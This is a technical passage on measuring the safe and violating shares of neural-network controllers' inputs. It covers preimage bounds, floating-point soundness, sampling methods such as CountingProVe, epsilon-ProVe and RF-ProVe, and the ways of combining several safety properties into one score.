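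Upright boxes are a clumsy material for this, as the unit square showed. Linear bounds can follow a sloping edge. Write z for x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 on the whole square. In this range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2 and never falls below the line z. Each line gives a region:

- An output above 0.5 is possible only where (z + 1)/2 > 0.5, which means x₁ + x₂ > 1. This half of the square encloses the unsafe set, so the violation rate is at most 50 per cent.
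- An output above 0.5 is certain where z > 0.5, which means x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. This triangle lies inside the unsafe set, so the violation rate is at least 12.5 per cent.

One cut into four boxes of side 0.5 closes the gap. Three of the boxes are safe, as before. In the top right box z is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, both lines coincide with the output, and the enclosure shrinks to the exact triangle. With output ranges alone, the same four boxes left 25 per cent undecided. (The example flatters the method, since the unsafe set of a larger network has many edges and needs many more cuts.)

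The lower line was a good choice, but any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, because it stays below ReLU(z) on this range. With α = 0, the bound shows only that the output is at least 0 and fills none of the unsafe set.

*PREMAP* (2024) uses linear bounds of this kind to compute both an enclosure and a filling. It cuts the input space into pieces, optimises the bounds on each piece and combines the results. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes the same procedure and an improved version, PREMAP2. PREMAP can be much faster than exact methods. On VCAS, a small collision-avoidance task, the 2026 survey lists 6,352 seconds for computing the unsafe set exactly and 12.8 seconds for PREMAP to cover 90.8 per cent of it.

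*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which computes only an outer bound on the unsafe set. For each of a set of directions in the input space, it computes a flat boundary beyond which no unsafe input can lie. The region inside all of these boundaries contains the unsafe set.

INVPROP's new step is to work backwards from the output as well. If the output on the uncut unit square is at least 0.5, the upper line requires (z + 1)/2 ≥ 0.5, so z cannot be negative. The output then equals z, so z must be at least 0.5. These two passes produce the exact triangle without cutting the square. In a larger network, the passes continue through all the layers, and each tightened bound can help tighten others. On one control benchmark, repeated passes reduced the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude.

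In that benchmark, a network sets the acceleration of a simple moving object with a position and a velocity. Kotha and colleagues enclosed the states from which the object would enter an obstacle up to ten time steps later. Their enclosure took 18 seconds to compute and had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, which they estimated from a million samples. The best earlier tool available to them took 43 seconds and produced an enclosure about 4,000 times too large. For a model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables, INVPROP's enclosure was more than 250 times smaller than the earlier tool's best.

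A region defined by linear constraints is convex, so if the violations lie in two opposite corners of the precondition, a single enclosure also includes the safe inputs between them, and the computed safe rate is too low. Splitting the input space first solves this in low dimensions. In a two-dimensional test with a nonconvex set, splitting the space into four quadrants reduced the ratio of enclosed to true volume from 4.39 to 1.14.

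The method becomes less precise or slower with many inputs. Kotha and colleagues expect it to work best in that case with plain boxes as enclosures and to struggle with rounder shapes. They also warn that their way of cutting might not scale to more dimensions, and that the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

### Network size and architecture

Nearly all the published fractions come from small networks. The exact counter's test networks had 64 hidden units, the ACAS Xu networks have 300, and the quadrotor benchmark has 73 units in total with the drone's physics included. The preimage methods in the 2026 survey ran on fully connected ReLU networks for collision avoidance and standard control exercises such as CartPole.

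Verifiers can handle far larger networks on narrower questions. Kotha and colleagues combined INVPROP with alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that small changes to a given image never alter the result of an object-detection network with 167,000 units and 8,112 inputs. Of the 116 cases that a quick first pass could not settle, the combination proved 54 within five minutes each, against 48 without INVPROP. Each case covers a tiny neighbourhood of one image and needs only a yes-or-no answer. Measuring the violating share of a wide precondition with thousands of inputs is much harder, because the program would have to trace the whole edge of the unsafe set.

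In a policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, the action also depends on an internal state that carries information from all earlier observations. A verifier could treat this state as additional inputs and put a box around it, but the box would contain many states that no real sequence of observations can produce. According to the 2026 survey, this leads to false counterexamples or overly cautious results, and how to describe the feasible states is still an open problem. Computing a safe rate is even harder, because the feasible states would have to form the denominator.

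Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, take a sequence of past inputs and compute how strongly each part should influence the result. The survey gives two reasons why they are hard to verify. The first is that this computation, unlike a ReLU network, is not piecewise linear. This may be the smaller obstacle, since Li and colleagues list softmax, the computation's main nonlinear step, among the operations that alpha-beta-CROWN can bound. The second is that the sequence can vary in length. A precondition without a fixed number of inputs is not a box, and the definitions of the safe rate don't include a way to measure its volume.

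### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Even for a small ReLU network, a proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers. A robot's controller uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that this rounding error can invalidate the guarantees verifiers claim to give.

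Rounding the ends of every interval outwards, as ReluVal does, solves only part of the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the real-number function and still miss outputs of the deployed network, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

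The order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs that the computer processes together, and on parallel processors it can change from run to run. Intervals computed in one order always contain the real-number result, but they may not contain the floating-point result of another order. The proof covers plain interval arithmetic, which ProVe uses, and the common symbolic methods.

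Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on image classifiers that they had deliberately altered to misbehave in some computing environments. One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier failed to detect at least two of the four kinds of hidden behaviour. (One kind never appeared in any of the eight environments they tried, although they argue that a sound verifier should still have covered it.)

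These networks were built to deceive, and rounding should affect an ordinary controller less. It changes the controller's action only where two scores are almost equal, and such inputs usually fill very little volume, so the safe rate should hardly change. The claim that no input in a verified region breaks the rule is more vulnerable, because a single exception makes it false. If the buyer does not trust the network's supplier, the verified share may be a poor guide to how the network behaves on the robot.

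According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds hold for the deployed network if its computing environment always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier reproduces that order, as well as the environment's precision and rounding rules. They did not build such a verifier. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error has a known limit that a proof can include.

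## Estimating the fraction by sampling

A program can also estimate the violation rate without proving anything. It draws inputs uniformly at random from the precondition, runs the network on each and counts how many outputs break the property. Because regions of equal volume are equally likely to receive a point, the share of violations in the sample estimates the violating share of the whole volume. A million such draws take about half a second on the ACAS Xu networks, where exact counting had not finished after 24 hours.

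### How many samples are enough

Each draw breaks the property with a probability equal to the true violation rate, VR. If k of n draws are violations, the estimate is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that this estimate misses VR by ε or more:

P(|k/n − VR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

(Here ε is the tolerated error, not the grid step of the earlier sections.) The factor 2 is there because the estimate can be too high or too low. To keep the chance of a miss at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

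n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 1.5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.01, so n = 5.298 / 0.00045, or about 11,800 runs of the network.

The formula does not include the number of inputs, because each run gives one yes or no however many inputs the network has, and only the proportion of yeses matters. The required sample therefore stays the same size as inputs are added, while the computation needed to split the precondition into boxes grows exponentially.

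Halving ε quadruples n, but n grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. This slow growth helps when an engineer wants several estimates to be right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most the sum of their individual chances of missing. To be 99 per cent sure of all 45 ACAS Xu estimates together, the engineer can allow each one 1/45 of the 1 per cent chance of missing, which raises n only to about 20,200.

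Such a sample is often enough to compare controllers. Among the six collision-avoidance models from 2021, the best had a violation rate of about 5 per cent and the worst about 50 per cent. An engineer could have told these two apart with 11,800 runs per model.

### Output ranges from sampled points

The first published safe rates, from 2020, also came from samples. But Corsi and colleagues used the samples to estimate each box's output range, a method they call semi-formal.

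A range estimated by sampling can be too narrow but never too wide, because every sampled output comes from a real input in the box. To find the true range, the sample must include the inputs that produce the smallest and largest outputs. These often lie in a corner of the box, and the share of the volume near any one corner shrinks as the number of network inputs grows.

Suppose the postcondition limits a single output and 1 per cent of a box violates it. Twenty random points all miss the violating part with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, and the method then labels the whole box safe. But a box with many violations seldom passes. Averaged over all possible samples, the violating volume that one test of one box wrongly labels safe is at most 1.8 per cent of the box's volume.

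This may be why the safe rates on three ACAS Xu properties came so close to Neurify's despite the narrow ranges. The semi-formal method was 726, 400 and 456 per cent faster than Neurify, which took 363, 240 and 274 seconds.

Corsi and colleagues also argued that standard empirical tests give a very imprecise safe rate, because a robot meets some situations far more often than others. This objection applies to simulated episodes, which visit the input space unevenly, but not to inputs drawn uniformly from the precondition. Uniform sampling doesn't require splitting the precondition into boxes, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a probabilistic bound on the error of the estimate.

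### Random halving in CountingProVe

CountingProVe is the randomised method that Marzari and colleagues proposed alongside their exact counter. It shrinks the precondition until an exact count is feasible and then scales the result up:

1. Try to count the violations in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If the time runs out, sample violating inputs from the box and find the median of their values along one input.
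3. Cut the box at the median, so that each part holds about half of the violations.
4. Toss a fair coin to decide which part to keep, and discard the other.
5. Return to step 1 with the part that remains.

If the cuts were perfectly balanced, each would halve the number of violations. After s cuts, the total would be 2ˢ times the number in the final box. In terms of rates, the estimate is

2^(s−β) × VR_final × α₁ × … × αₛ,

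where VR_final is the violation rate in the final box and αᵢ is the fraction of the volume that the i-th cut kept. The factor 2^(−β) deliberately lowers the estimate, for a reason that the proof makes clear.

The estimate is right on average even if the cuts are unbalanced. Wherever a cut lies, each violation has a 1/2 chance of being kept by the coin toss, so it has a 1/2ˢ chance of being kept through s tosses. Suppose a bad cut leaves all 1,000 violations on one side. The coin toss then keeps either all of them, for an estimate of 2,000, or none, for an estimate of 0. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average estimate is still 1,000.

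With the factor 2^(−β), the average estimate is 2^(−β) × VR. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Setting c = 2^β shows that a single estimate exceeds the true violation rate with probability at most 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02, which only limits this probability to 98.6 per cent, so they repeated the procedure 350 times and kept the smallest estimate. That estimate is too high only if all 350 are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−0.02 × 350) = 2^(−7), or 0.78 per cent. The smallest estimate is therefore a lower limit on the violation rate with at least 99.2 per cent confidence.

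CountingProVe computes the upper limit by applying the same procedure to the safe inputs. This gives a lower limit on the safe rate, which CountingProVe subtracts from 100 per cent.

The paper assigns the resulting interval the same 99.2 per cent confidence as each of its ends, which is slightly too high. Each end can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.78 per cent, so by the union bound the interval can be wrong with up to twice that probability, and the proof supports only 98.4 per cent confidence for the interval as a whole. Hoeffding's inequality includes the same factor of 2. Increasing the repetitions per end from 350 to 383 would be enough to guarantee 99 per cent.

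CountingProVe's intervals are wide for the time they take. Marzari and colleagues ran it on 34 networks for the second ACAS Xu property, for about four hours each, and got intervals 2.83 percentage points wide on average. For network 2.7, the interval for the violation rate was 2.35 to 5.22 per cent and took 240 minutes. In their next paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) drew a million uniform samples for the same network in half a second and found 97.35 per cent of them safe. That is a violation rate of 2.65 per cent, and by Hoeffding's inequality the true rate lies between 2.49 and 2.81 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The computers differed, but not by enough to explain the difference in running time.

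The rates in the two papers are consistent. The later paper includes 33 of the 34 networks, and for each of these, the sampled estimate falls inside the CountingProVe interval.

Part of the interval's width comes from β. Even if every cut were balanced, both limits would include the factor 2^(−β), and the interval would be 1 − 2^(−β) wide. That is 1.4 points for β = 0.02 and 65 points for β = 1.5. An experiment on a network with a true rate of 55.22 per cent shows the trade-off between width and running time. With β = 1.5 and five repetitions, CountingProVe returned 19.39 to 84.35 per cent after 32 seconds. With β = 0.02 and 350 repetitions, it returned 54.13 to 57.5 per cent after 34 minutes.

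CountingProVe also depends on the kind of sampling it is meant to improve on. It used a sample size of 3 million to find the medians on the ACAS Xu networks, about 250 times the 11,800 draws needed to estimate the fraction directly with an interval of similar width.

The idea comes from counting the solutions of logic formulas, where solutions can be so rare that random guessing never finds one. In principle, halving could also detect violations too rare for uniform sampling, but CountingProVe looks for the violations by uniform sampling and cuts at random if it finds none. Most repetitions then probably end in a box without violations, and a single one of these makes the lower limit 0, which is correct but uninformative.

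### Tolerance limits and ε-ProVe

The half-second estimate for network 2.7 does not show where the violations lie. Marzari and colleagues designed ε-ProVe to find boxes that are almost certainly safe at all or nearly all points. It refines the 2020 method by adding a final unit to the network that computes a single margin, positive when the property holds and negative when it fails. It also draws 3,500 points per box, a number chosen to support a statistical guarantee. The program labels a box safe if every sampled margin is at least 0 and violating if every one is negative. Otherwise, it splits the box.

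The guarantee rests on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942 about the smallest and largest values in a sample. Rank all the inputs in a box by their margin and call the lowest 0.5 per cent of the volume the tail. If at least one sampled point lands in the tail, then at least 99.5 per cent of the box has margins no lower than the smallest one sampled. The sample misses the tail only if all n points land in the other 99.5 per cent, which happens with probability 0.995ⁿ. For a general fraction R, the confidence is

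1 − Rⁿ.

This argument holds for any network structure and any number of inputs. For one box, 1,378 points give 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of it is safe. To have the same confidence in 10,000 boxes at once, the program needs about 3,200 points in each, which is why it uses 3,500.

Strictly, the calculation should cover every box the program tests, not only those it returns, because each test is another chance for a lucky sample. With 3,500 points per box, the 99.9 per cent figure holds for up to about 41,000 tests.

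On network 2.7, ε-ProVe returned 2,165 boxes in 23.6 seconds. They filled 95.69 per cent of the precondition, less than the sampled safe rate of 97.35 per cent, because the program discards boxes that are still mixed when it stops splitting. The shortfall averaged 1.27 per cent over all the networks tested and was largest on a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, where the boxes covered 52.95 per cent and the sampled safe rate was 55.93 per cent.

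Up to 0.5 per cent of each box may violate the property, so these boxes are not verified regions. Marzari and colleagues checked this on a two-input network by running ProVe on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. Two contained violations, which made up 0.031 and 0.049 per cent of their respective volumes. Multiplying the reported safe rate by 0.995 therefore gives a more cautious estimate. For network 2.7, this lowers the rate from 95.69 to 95.21 per cent.

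The paper also proves that the boxes cover a minimum share of the safe set, but only if the safe set divides exactly into upright boxes whose sides are all at least k times the smallest step. The boxes found then cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe set, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 20, this is 59 per cent for five inputs and 10 per cent for 22. A safe set with a sloping edge, like the one in the unit-square example, does not divide into such boxes. The measured shortfalls are better evidence of how much ε-ProVe finds.

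### Fewer boxes with RF-ProVe

Thousands of boxes are hard to inspect, and on some tasks ε-ProVe runs out of memory. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method meant to describe the same sets with fewer boxes. It builds on random forests, which train many decision trees on random parts of the data. A decision tree sorts inputs by comparisons such as "is x₁ below 0.3?", so each of its end points, or leaves, corresponds to an upright box.

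RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains the trees to separate those with the output of interest from the rest. It collects the box for every leaf that contains only inputs of interest, tests each box with fresh random points, and discards it if any point lacks the output of interest. It keeps adding boxes from more trees until they cover a preset share of the set.

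A leaf can look pure simply because few of the 20,000 points landed in it, so the fresh points are essential. On Lunar Lander, a standard simulated spacecraft-landing task, using them reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from 3.54 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

RF-ProVe accepts leaves that already contain enough training points and skips the new test for them. The statistical argument does not quite cover this shortcut, because it requires the box to be fixed before the points are drawn. Here, the tree used the training points to set the edges of the boxes so that they exclude the wrong points. The measured errors still stayed within the stated limit of 0.5 per cent.

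RF-ProVe's theorem on how much of the set it finds has little bearing on the experiments, because with four inputs and trees as deep as those Marzari and colleagues used, the theorem requires more than 1.4 billion training points. Their coverage figures come from a separate sample of 10,000 points.

### Coverage, error and time compared

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reproduces this comparison's results for four methods. VCAS is the small aircraft collision-avoidance task from the previous section, and Dubins rejoin is a formation-flying task. Each cell gives coverage, error and running time.

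| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | not run | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | not run | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | not run | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

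"Coverage" here is the share of the unsafe set that the method found. It is not a safe rate or a share of the precondition. If 3 per cent of a precondition is unsafe and a method reaches 90 per cent coverage, its boxes contain violations worth 2.7 per cent of the precondition, and the other 0.3 per cent lies somewhere outside them. (The survey speaks of unsafe sets, but the conditions in the original experiments simply pick out an action. In CartPole, for instance, the set contains the inputs on which the network pushes the cart to the left.)

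Most of the coverage figures are weak evidence of which method is better. Marzari and colleagues set a coverage target of 90 per cent for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75 per cent for the other two tasks, and the methods stop soon after reaching it. The differences of about one percentage point in the first three rows are also small enough to be sampling noise. PREMAP's figures are subject to this noise too, because it proves that its boxes are correct but estimates their coverage from 10,000 samples.

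The Dubins rejoin results are more informative because only RF-ProVe reached the target there. It needed 136 boxes, while PREMAP had produced 1,002 and ε-ProVe 4,929 when they stopped. But on CartPole and Lunar Lander, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe.

"Error" is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the set, and how much it matters depends on what the boxes mark. If they mark unsafe inputs, the error is safe inputs that an engineer would treat as dangerous. This is mostly harmless, and the violations the boxes miss are the greater concern. If the boxes mark safe inputs, the error is violations inside regions the engineer would trust.

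### What a proof adds to a sample

Uniform sampling is a very good way to estimate the violation rate. It was faster and more precise than CountingProVe, needs no grid, and works for any architecture that a computer can run. It also avoids the mismatch between real numbers and floating-point arithmetic, as long as the test computer performs the operations the same way as the robot's computer.

Verification still has an advantage when the location of the violations matters, for example when engineers want to retrain a network on its unsafe inputs or block its actions there. Sampling also locates the violating points it hits, and RF-ProVe shows that trees can turn such points into boxes. But a proof about a box rules out exceptions, while a statistical guarantee allows some and does not show where they are.

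A verifier can also compute bounds on the violation rate that are certain to hold, without relying on a sample. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call methods with such bounds sound, distinguish them from "probably sound" ones such as ε-ProVe, and argue that critical applications call for certainty. Their tool splits the input space into boxes and adds up the probability of those it has proved safe or unsafe, which gives lower and upper bounds that tighten as it runs. It works for any input distribution that has a density, including the uniform one. On an ACAS Xu robustness study it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound tool.

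Such limits are not always available. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports that a branch-and-bound tool timed out on every ACAS Xu network in its comparison. Their certainty also matters less when the question is only how large the violation rate is, because more draws can make the chance of a bad sample very small. Increasing the number of draws from about 11,800 to about 47,600 reduces that chance from 1 per cent to one in a billion, at the same accuracy of 1.5 points.

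Sampling cannot prove that a network has no violations, however many inputs are drawn. If a network violates the property on one input in a million, the chance that n random draws all miss the violations is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at n ≈ 3 million. An engineer who draws 3 million samples and finds no violations can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below one in a million, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

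On a small network, sampling can still rule out very low rates. At half a second per million draws, 3 million draws take 1.5 seconds. The same test takes about 25 minutes for a rate of one in a billion and about 17 days for one in a trillion.

ACAS Xu network 3.3 shows the difference a proof makes. CountingProVe put its violation rate on the second property between 0 and 2.54 per cent. ε-ProVe labelled the entire precondition safe after one sample of 3,500 points, but it would do the same about 70 per cent of the time for a network that breaks the rule on one input in 10,000. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that network 3.3 has no violations at all. (The table of CountingProVe results nevertheless lists it among the networks that break the property.)

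A violation too rare to appear in a uniform sample can still matter if the robot often returns to the situation where it occurs, or if someone can choose the robot's inputs.

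## Combining several properties into one score

Engineers usually write several safety properties for one controller, and each property has its own safe rate. To rank controllers or plot one curve over a training run, they must combine these rates into one number, the safety score. The published rule is a plain average. Corsi and colleagues introduced the safe rate in 2020 and used this average with two properties for CartPole, two for a wheeled robot and two for each joint of a mechanical arm.

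Later papers are less clear about the rule. In 2021 Corsi and colleagues defined the rates for "a set of behavioral properties" with one input domain, which does not say what to do when the preconditions differ. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes the violation rate as the percentage of properties that cause a violation. Taken literally, that would mean counting failed properties, but the paper reports averages of the usual rates.

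### The average and its alternatives

Suppose the precondition of property A covers 10 per cent of the state space, which is the set of all inputs the network can receive, and the precondition of property B covers 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that the preconditions do not overlap and the verifier leaves nothing undecided. If the network violates A on 2 per cent of A's precondition and B on 40 per cent of B's, the violations fill 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 per cent of the state space.

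For k properties, let sᵢ be the safe rate of property i and Vᵢ the volume of its precondition. V is the volume of all preconditions, with overlaps counted once. F is the volume of inputs where at least one applicable property fails, and D is the volume of the state space. The engineer chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1, based on how bad a violation of each property would be.

| Rule | Formula | Score in the example |
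|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k | 79% |
| Pooled rate | (V₁s₁ + … + Vₖsₖ) / (V₁ + … + Vₖ) | 97.6% |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₖ) | 60% |
| Joint rate: all applicable properties hold | 1 − F/V | 97.6% |
| Severity-weighted sum, with weight 0.9 on B | w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ | 63.8% |
| Share of the state space without a known violation | 1 − F/D | 99.76% |

The joint rate equals the pooled rate here only because the preconditions do not overlap.

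The mean and the pooled rate are also weighted sums, although nobody chose their weights for safety reasons. The pooled rate weights A at 0.99 and B at 0.01, in proportion to their volumes, while the mean weights each property at 0.5. Under the mean, a violating input in B counts a hundred times as much as one in A, because B's precondition is a hundred times smaller. This factor comes from the sizes of the boxes, though it may be sensible if B describes an imminent collision.

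The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose retraining removes every violation of B but raises the violation rate of A from 2 to 4 per cent. The mean rises from 79 to 98 per cent and the minimum from 60 to 96. The pooled rate falls from 97.6 to 96.0 per cent, because the violating volume has grown from 0.24 to 0.4 per cent of the state space. Which network is better depends on how much worse it is to violate B than A, which the volumes don't measure. In the severity-weighted sum, the retrained network scores higher whenever B's weight is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. An engineer who cannot settle on exact weights may still be sure that B's weight is above this threshold.

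The mean and the pooled rate are equal for many published property lists because the properties are mirror images with the same volume. The two CartPole properties, for example, cover a pole leaning to one side and to the other. However, the pooled rate fails if a list mixes ordinary properties with ones whose preconditions have zero volume, like those for the mechanical arm. A zero-volume property has no weight in the pooled rate, even if the network always breaks it.

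If some inputs are undecided, the engineer can get a lower and an upper limit for the score by applying the chosen rule twice, first with the proved safe rates and then with 100 per cent minus the proved violation rates. If the rule takes the minimum, the two limits may come from different properties. For example, if one property's true safe rate is between 90 and 96 per cent and another's is between 92 and 93 per cent, the minimum is between 90 and 93 per cent.

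### How wording changes the score

As the drone rule showed, doubling the size of a precondition without adding violations halves the violation rate. When a score merges several properties, an engineer can also change it by adding or splitting properties. The table applies four such changes to the example, one at a time, without changing the network.

| Change to the list | Mean | Pooled rate | Minimum | State space without a known violation |
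|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 97.6% | 60% | 99.76% |
| Add a property that always holds and covers another 5% of the state space | 86% | 98.4% | 60% | 99.76% |
| Double B's precondition without new violations | 89% | 97.6% | 80% | 99.76% |
| Split A into two halves with equal violation rates | 85.3% | 97.6% | 60% | 99.76% |
| Split B into two halves, one of which has all the violations | 72.7% | 97.6% | 20% | 99.76% |

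The mean is the easiest to inflate. Adding any property with a safe rate of 100 per cent raises it by 7 points, even if the network was certain to satisfy that property or its precondition is very small. Splitting a property in two changes the mean and sometimes the minimum, although the two halves together require the same thing as the original. Splitting does not change the pooled rate, but adding a large and easy property raises it.

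The way a property is translated from words into intervals can change the size of its precondition by far more than a factor of two. In 2022 Marzari and colleagues wrote five properties for a mobile robot with 51 laser readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first property applies when an obstacle is near to the left. Its formula requires ten of the readings to all be below 0.25 and leaves the rest free, so the precondition fills 0.25¹⁰ of the state space, or about one part in a million. If one low reading out of the ten were enough, the precondition would fill 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Both are reasonable translations of the same words, but a nearby chair leg that only one beam hits would satisfy only the second.

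The strictness of the postcondition also matters. Suppose a robot can turn left, go straight or turn right. If it chose at random, it would violate "never turn right" a third of the time and "always turn left" two thirds of the time. A violation rate of 30 per cent is hardly better than chance on the first property and much better than chance on the second, but it counts the same in the mean.

### Overlapping preconditions

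When several properties apply to the same inputs, their separate rates do not determine how often all of them hold. Take three properties with the same precondition and a safe rate of 95 per cent each. If the network breaks all three on the same inputs, they hold together on 95 per cent of the precondition. If it never breaks more than one at a time, the violations add up to 15 per cent, and the properties hold together on only 85 per cent. In general, for a shared precondition and violation rates v₁, …, vₖ,

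1 − (v₁ + … + vₖ) ≤ joint rate ≤ 1 − max(v₁, …, vₖ).

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0. When the preconditions differ, the same limits hold for the joint rate over all of them, with each vᵢ replaced by Vᵢvᵢ/V.

Multiplying the three safe rates gives 85.7 per cent, but this assumes the violations are independent. A network that responds badly to a situation may well break several rules at once.

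A network can therefore be better on every property and still worse overall. The network that breaks all three properties on the same 5 per cent of inputs has a joint rate of 95 per cent. A network that breaks each property on 4 per cent of inputs, never two at a time, has a higher mean, pooled rate and minimum, but its joint rate is 88 per cent.

To measure the joint rate, a program can check all applicable properties on each box into which it has divided the input space, and count the box as safe only if it proves every one. Sampling is simpler, since one run of the network on an input is enough to check any number of postconditions. But the sample must be uniform over the union of the preconditions, and drawing separately from each precondition box would favour the overlaps. A standard correction is to pick a precondition box with probability proportional to its volume, draw a point uniformly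 from it, and keep the point with probability 1/m, where m is the number of preconditions that contain it.

Overlap can also give one requirement extra weight. The five properties from 2022 are, in words:

1. If an obstacle is near on the left, go straight or turn right.
2. If an obstacle is near on the right, go straight or turn left.
3. If obstacles are near on the left and in front, turn right.
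4. If obstacles are near on the right and in front, turn left.
5. If obstacles are near on the left and on the right, go straight.

The fifth property adds no requirement, because the first two together already require the policy to go straight between two obstacles. It still has one-fifth of the weight in the mean, so the mean counts failures in narrow passages more than once.

### Conflicting properties

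The same list contains a contradiction. When there are obstacles on the left, on the right and in front, the third property requires turning right, the fourth turning left and the fifth going straight, so no network can satisfy all three. The two properties that Corsi and colleagues wrote for their wheeled robot in 2020 are worded almost identically to the third and fourth, and conflict in the same situation.

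Conflicts between properties limit the score a controller can reach. Suppose two properties have preconditions of equal volume that overlap on a share c of each, and the properties cannot both hold in the overlap. At least one then fails at every input there, so their violation rates satisfy v₁ + v₂ ≥ c, and the mean violation rate is at least c/2. With an overlap of 10 per cent, no controller can have a mean safe rate above 95 per cent.

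If the 2022 properties describe the right side as they do the left, with ten readings below 0.25, the preconditions of the third and fourth overlap in only about a millionth of each. The conflict between them then has practically no effect on the highest possible score, although dead ends are ordinary for a robot without a map. Engineers should therefore look for conflicts in the properties themselves.

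Two boxes overlap if their intervals overlap on every input, which a program can check quickly. The program must then test whether some action satisfies all the properties that apply in the overlap. Checking the properties in pairs is not enough. If a robot can only turn left, turn right or go straight, then "never turn left", "never turn right" and "never go straight" are compatible two at a time, but together they rule out every action.

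An engineer can remove a conflict in several ways:

- Narrow the preconditions until they no longer overlap. The drone rule of Corsi and colleagues applies only if the other directions are free, so it can never clash with its mirror image. But neither rule then applies between two close obstacles.
- Write a separate property for the overlap, with an action that is acceptable there, such as stopping.
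- Rank the properties, so that a lower one applies only where no higher one does.

The robot must be able to stop. The wheeled robot from 2020 moves forward at constant speed and can only choose its turning rate, so in a dead end every action may lead to a collision. The conflict then comes from a fault in the robot's design, and rewording the properties would only hide that fault. Until engineers resolve a conflict, they can leave the overlap out of the rates and report its volume separately.

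### The part of the state space with no property

Let C be the share of the state space that at least one property covers:

C = |X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ| / |D|,

where X₁, …, Xₖ are the preconditions, D is now the state space itself and the bars stand for volume. For two properties, the numerator is |X₁| + |X₂| − |X₁ ∩ X₂|. In the example with A and B, C is 10.1 per cent. The score contains no information about the other 89.9 per cent.

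The 99.76 per cent in the first table is misleading because it counts every input without a property as free of known violations. Those inputs have no known violations only because nobody has defined what a violation would be for them. By the same method, a controller with no properties at all would score 100 per cent. If the network's behaviour were unacceptable on all the inputs without a property, the share with acceptable behaviour would be 9.86 per cent.

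Published property lists often cover little of the state space. Each CartPole property restricts all four inputs, to intervals that span 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the scale. The product is 0.018, so the two properties together cover 3.6 per cent of the state space. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) give the example of a robot with five distance readings that must not move forward if there is an obstacle straight ahead and free space on both sides. The property restricts each reading to an interval 0.05 wide, so it covers 0.05⁵ of the state space, or one part in 3.2 million.

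Low coverage by volume can be acceptable because a robot may never meet most combinations of readings. Weighting inputs by how often they occur gives a different figure. But if C is low, the engineer should still ask which ordinary situations have no property. Writing more properties by hand is hard, which is why Corsi and colleagues settled for two broad rules in their aircraft test. Marzari and colleagues say that earlier work using violation rates in training relied on only three to five high-level properties, and that even these may be impossible to write for a machine with many joints, such as a four-legged robot.

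### Collecting properties during training

The method in the 2023 paper, CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), builds the list from the robot's own accidents in simulation:

1. When the robot collides, CROP takes the observation and the action from the step before.
2. It builds a small box around that observation, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ on every input xᵢ.
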